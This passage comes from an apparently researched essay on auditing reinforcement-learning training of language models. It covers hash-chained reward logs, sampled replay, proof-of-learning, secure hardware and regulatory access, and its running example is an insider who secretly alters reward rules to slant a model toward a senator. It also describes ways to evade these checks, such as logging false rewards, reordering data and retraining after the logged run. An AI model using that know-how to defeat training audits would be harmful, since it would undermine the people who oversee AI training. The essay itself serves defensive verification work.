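Here H is the hash function, and each hash depends on the one before it. If somebody alters an old score, that record's hash and all later hashes no longer match. An insider who controls the whole log could recalculate the hashes, so the developer should send the latest one to an outside party after every step. The outside party receives only a short string and learns nothing about the rewards. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest storage that physically prevents overwriting and regular checks of the hashes.

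A chain of hashes protects a record only after the program has written it. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, built a hashed log for small reinforcement learning agents on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole. A verifier repeated the recorded actions and checked that they led to the recorded results. Liu points out that this check can't establish that the recorder was honest, and doesn't recover the agents' changing parameters. If the program logs a false reward, that reward still gets a valid hash. The logging code should therefore read the same number that the program uses to update the model, and the signed list should include a hash of the logging code.

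### What an auditor can replay

The program calculates the reward only once the response is complete, so an auditor with the stored response, the prompt, its metadata and the rule in force at that step can recalculate it without running the trained model. The auditor can also replay other parts of the step, at greater cost:

| What the auditor replays | What the auditor needs | What the replay could expose |
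|---|---|---|
| Total rewards and advantages | Stored component scores and the signed rules | Weights that nobody approved |
| Component scores | Stored responses, with the original scorers and judges | Altered judge instructions |
| Parameter updates | Saved model and optimiser states, stored responses and advantages, GPUs | Updates based on rewards that differ from the logged ones |
| Responses | Saved models, random seeds, matching hardware | Responses that a different model wrote |

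An auditor can recalculate the totals for the whole run but can replay only a sample of the updates, because replaying an update takes roughly as much computation as that part of the original step. Neither check is enough alone. If the auditor replays the updates but accepts the logged rewards, the senator route passes, because the program did use those rewards.

If the rule applied throughout the run, a small random sample of steps will very likely include an affected one. In the running example, about 87% of steps contain a prompt about the senator, so a sample of three steps has a 99.8% chance of including at least one of them. If the rule applied for only 100 of the 1,000 steps, about 87 steps are affected, and a random sample of 10 has a 60% chance of including one. A sample of 30 has a 94% chance.

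The auditor also has to be able to detect altered rewards by replaying an update. Suppose the log holds the rewards from the normal weights, but the program trained on the altered ones, reversing the push from about 2 of the 512 prompts in a step. If every prompt pushes the parameters about equally hard, in unrelated directions, the whole update changes by about an eighth. This estimate is rough, partly because most training programs carry over some momentum from earlier steps. The auditor would first need to replay several steps known to have used the logged rewards, to learn how closely a replay normally matches the original update.

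Even an honest replay may not match the original run exactly, because computers round numbers after each calculation. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, show that adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the rounded total. Different types of GPU add numbers in different orders because they divide up the work differently. In the paper's experiments, repeated runs produced identical models on one type of GPU but different models across types. Regenerated text is especially likely to differ, because a tiny difference in probability can change one word and then everything after it.

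A judge model that samples its output can give the same response a different score each time. The log should contain the judge's full reply, so that the auditor can at least confirm that the program extracted the score correctly. The auditor can then rerun the judge several times on the same response. If those scores average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a logged score of 0.9 needs an explanation.

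A scoring service run by another company may no longer exist by the time of the audit. Saved requests and replies show what the service returned, but not whether it would have treated another senator the same way. For important reward components, the developer should keep a runnable copy of the scorer, or require the supplier to keep one, until the audit is over.

### Connecting the updates to the final weights

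Proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021, uses sampled replay to connect a training record to a finished model. The cleverhans blog post *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021) explains the method. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier repeats the training from one checkpoint and accepts the next checkpoint if the result is close enough to it. The post sets the allowed difference at about a hundredth of the average distance between two models trained separately with the same data and settings.

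Forgers can exploit this tolerance. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes published attacks in which a forger chooses a starting model close to the final one, or designs or reorders the data so that each update moves in a convenient direction. Proof-of-learning was also meant to settle disputes over who trained a model, so it only has to stop forgers who spend less on computing than the original trainer did, whereas a developer with something to hide might spend more.

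Choi and colleagues propose a stricter standard, proof-of-training-data, in which a developer must show which data produced the model. Their protocol calculates a random seed from hashes of the dataset, and the seed determines the model's initial weights and the order of the training data. Changing one example changes the whole order, which prevents the known attacks.

Their protocol also uses the tendency of models to fit recent training data unusually well for a while. The verifier measures this for an example d and a checkpoint W:

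M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so M is high for examples the model has partly memorised. M should jump at the checkpoint just after training on d. If it doesn't, the verifier checks that segment by retraining it. Excluding any retraining, running these tests on 1% of the training data takes about 1.3% of the original computation.

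Choi and colleagues' method misses small additions of data, even when they are large enough to plant a backdoor. They also state that it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because nobody knows the data in advance. A developer could commit to the prompts and their order before the run, but not to responses that the model hasn't written yet.

Srivastava and colleagues want a third-party auditor to be able to repeat the whole training run exactly, even on a different type of GPU. The trainer calculates with more precision than the final model needs, then rounds each result. When a result is so close to a rounding boundary that another GPU might round it the other way, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. If the trainer was honest, both should then get identical parameters.

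The parties compare hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree, where each hash above the bottom row covers the hashes beneath it. If the top hashes differ, the parties work down the tree to find the first checkpoint that differs. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons, and the result is specific enough to present in court.

Training took 1.2–1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3–1.7 times as long for the auditor. The larger of the two models tested had only 117 million parameters, and the researchers left training across many machines for future work. The auditor also has to pay for a second full run, and the developer must trust the auditor with the model's parameters. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for that trust, but they are very slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes for one training step on 16 images, compared with six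 seconds for their own method.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for checking training without a second full run. It is designed for a client who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model. AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few steps. The company sends the client hashes of the values at the edges of each block. The client then chooses which blocks to check, and secure hardware recalculates them without revealing the model. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false, checking a random 1% of all blocks has about a 65% chance of finding at least one false block.

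Recording the hashes slowed the training of a 14-billion-parameter model by 11–28%, depending on the size of the blocks. Storage could be a bigger problem, because the system kept 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, the 4.1 million responses in the running example would need at least 358 terabytes, nearly 9,000 times as much as their text takes up.

An auditor who knows where tampering would occur can detect it more often with fewer checks. If 10% of the training examples were poisoned, checking a random 20% of all blocks would catch it 36% of the time, while checking 10% of just the blocks that receive the data would catch it 98% of the time. An auditor concerned about reward rules can likewise focus on the reward calculation and the updates that use it. But AFTUNE assumes that the client supplies a fixed dataset, so reinforcement learning would need a version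 that also commits to the responses and rewards as training produces them.

### What secure hardware can attest

Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the computer and from its administrators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that this hardware signs a measurement of the software present at launch. The signature traces back to the manufacturer, so a remote auditor can check which program started.

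An attested program can still load a malicious settings file after launch. If the routing table is in a separate file, the program must hash that file and include the hash in its signed output. The same applies to the dataset, the classifiers and the judges. If the program gets scores from an outside service, it can show only which reply it received.

Attesting a whole training run is harder than attesting one computer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) states that secure GPU systems did not yet support work across several GPUs, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of chips. The Blackwell paper, from August, describes encrypted links between the GPUs in one system. This is clear progress, but it doesn't show that attestation works for a frontier training cluster.

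A developer could put only the most sensitive part of the program in secure hardware. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes such a design for training that protects the privacy of people in the data. A secure processor holds the model's state and the checking code. Ordinary GPUs do the heavy calculations, and the processor repeats a random selection of them. For reward rules, the secure part could choose the route, add up the weighted scores and sign each result. These calculations are small, but a judge that is a large model would still need secure GPUs.

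Secure hardware also requires trust in its maker. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

### Whether any of this covers reinforcement learning

Recent work on reinforcement learning mostly checks which model wrote the responses. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained with the help of computers whose owners the developers had no reason to trust. Along with its responses, each computer sent a compact commitment to the calculations that produced them. Validators could check a commitment up to 100 times faster than the computer had generated the text, and the owners didn't know which responses the validators would check. The method, *TOPLOC* (2025), detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests, without false alarms.

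*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar check for group-relative training of 7-billion-parameter models. The check compares some of the model's internal values for each token and allows for small differences between machines. Such checks can stop someone from substituting another model's responses, but they don't test the reward, so a run could pass them with any set of reward weights.

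The records in *FSPO* come closer, because they connect the code, configuration and evaluator's results to the reported training figures. However, its checklist marks the training program's records as "recorded" and uses "verified" only for a separate part that the researchers replayed. Liu replayed recorded reinforcement learning steps, but with tiny networks and on one type of hardware.

An auditor could combine these methods by checking that the right checkpoint generated the responses, recalculating every reward, and replaying a sample of updates. None of these works tests that combination on a large language model with conditional rewards. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) warned that repeating a training run is especially difficult when reinforcement learning uses a learned reward model, because the verifier must then reproduce two models.

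### Training outside the record

A complete and accurate log of a training run doesn't rule out further training after that run ended. A short extra run on questions about the senator could change the model without affecting any earlier record.

The simplest defence is to compare the hash of the released model with the last hash in the log. If they match, nobody has changed the parameters since that log entry. They will often differ for ordinary reasons, such as developers merging, compressing or further training the model before release. Each of these steps needs a signed record of the model's hash before and after it, so that the records link the log to the released model. If a record is missing, the auditor can't tell what happened at that step, though the gap doesn't prove tampering.

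The comparison has to continue after release. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking that the models answering users still match an approved hash, and requiring several people to authorise each deployment. Hash checks are easier after release than during training, when the parameters change at every step and there is no fixed hash to compare against. But companies at Forethought's Plan C don't reliably prevent model swaps.

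The record also has to go back far enough to show whether an insider altered the starting model. If one did, every later step can be genuine and the final model will still be slanted. The auditor should ask for records of earlier stages, or at least test the starting model on the same political questions as the final one.

When records are missing, the models may contain some evidence. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tests whether particular prompts were used in a model's reinforcement learning by comparing the released model with an earlier checkpoint, without training logs. The test works best for prompts on which training clearly changed the model, and the auditor has to supply the candidate prompts. It could support a suspicion that the model was trained on prompts about one senator, but it wouldn't reveal which reward the program used.

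### Who has to show these records

An auditor can use this evidence only if a law or a contract gives access to it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, examine three sets of rules that address risks inside AI companies:

| Rules | What they require | Whether they reach reward rules |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published plan for catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and regular reports | Only if the developer's plan includes them |
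| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Substantially the same | Only if the developer's plan includes them |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Protection against insider threats, and a description of security measures for the European AI Office | Perhaps, as part of those measures |

The two state laws set no minimum standard for the plan, so a developer could comply without showing a reward rule to anyone. A slant towards one senator would also probably not count as a catastrophic risk. The European code mentions insiders directly, but binds only the companies that sign it. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* argues more broadly that documentation requirements such as those in the EU's AI Act depend on the provider's own claims, with no technical proof behind them.

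Delaney and colleagues want companies to report more than these laws require. They list corrupted training code and corrupted AI-based evaluators among the ways an insider could sabotage later models, and a tampered reward rule or judge fits that description. But the evidence they recommend on insiders covers only staff vetting, access, monitoring and past incidents. It doesn't include routing tables or reward logs, so a regulator could learn how many people have access to a model without learning whether anyone had changed its reward.

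Any agreement with an outside auditor, even one who works inside the company, should therefore explicitly grant access to the signed rules, the logs for each response, and the hashes for every stage up to release. It should also let the auditor choose which steps to replay, because a good result on steps the company selected is weak evidence.

### How much to disclose

Developers can reasonably object to opening these records, because competitors could learn from the reward rules and insiders from a description of the defences.

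Trade secrecy is the easier problem. A developer can publish hashes during training without revealing the rules behind them, and show the rules later to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes running the checks on a secure cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection or permanent storage. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses secure hardware to test a model without exposing the model or the test data. Either method could let an auditor recalculate rewards and take away only the results, although someone still has to read the routing table to judge whether its rules are fair.

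Delaney and colleagues propose that companies send regulators evidence about insider threats in a confidential annex, separate from the public report, so that dishonest employees can't use the evidence to find gaps in monitoring. Some of the checks also depend on secrecy. In AFTUNE, for instance, the company must commit to the hashes before it learns which blocks the client will check.

Confidentiality has drawbacks, however. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reports are useful only if regulators have the capacity to assess them, and the public can't tell whether anybody has read a confidential annex. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing knowledge of data filters between teams, but note that this slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who know the whole system.

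The company could sensibly keep monitoring thresholds, access details and future samples confidential. It could safely publish who audited the reward rules, which training stages the audit covered, how many records were missing and whether the auditor found undeclared rules. The auditor should send the confidential findings directly to the regulator. If the findings go through the company's management first, an executive who ordered the change could decide what the regulator sees.
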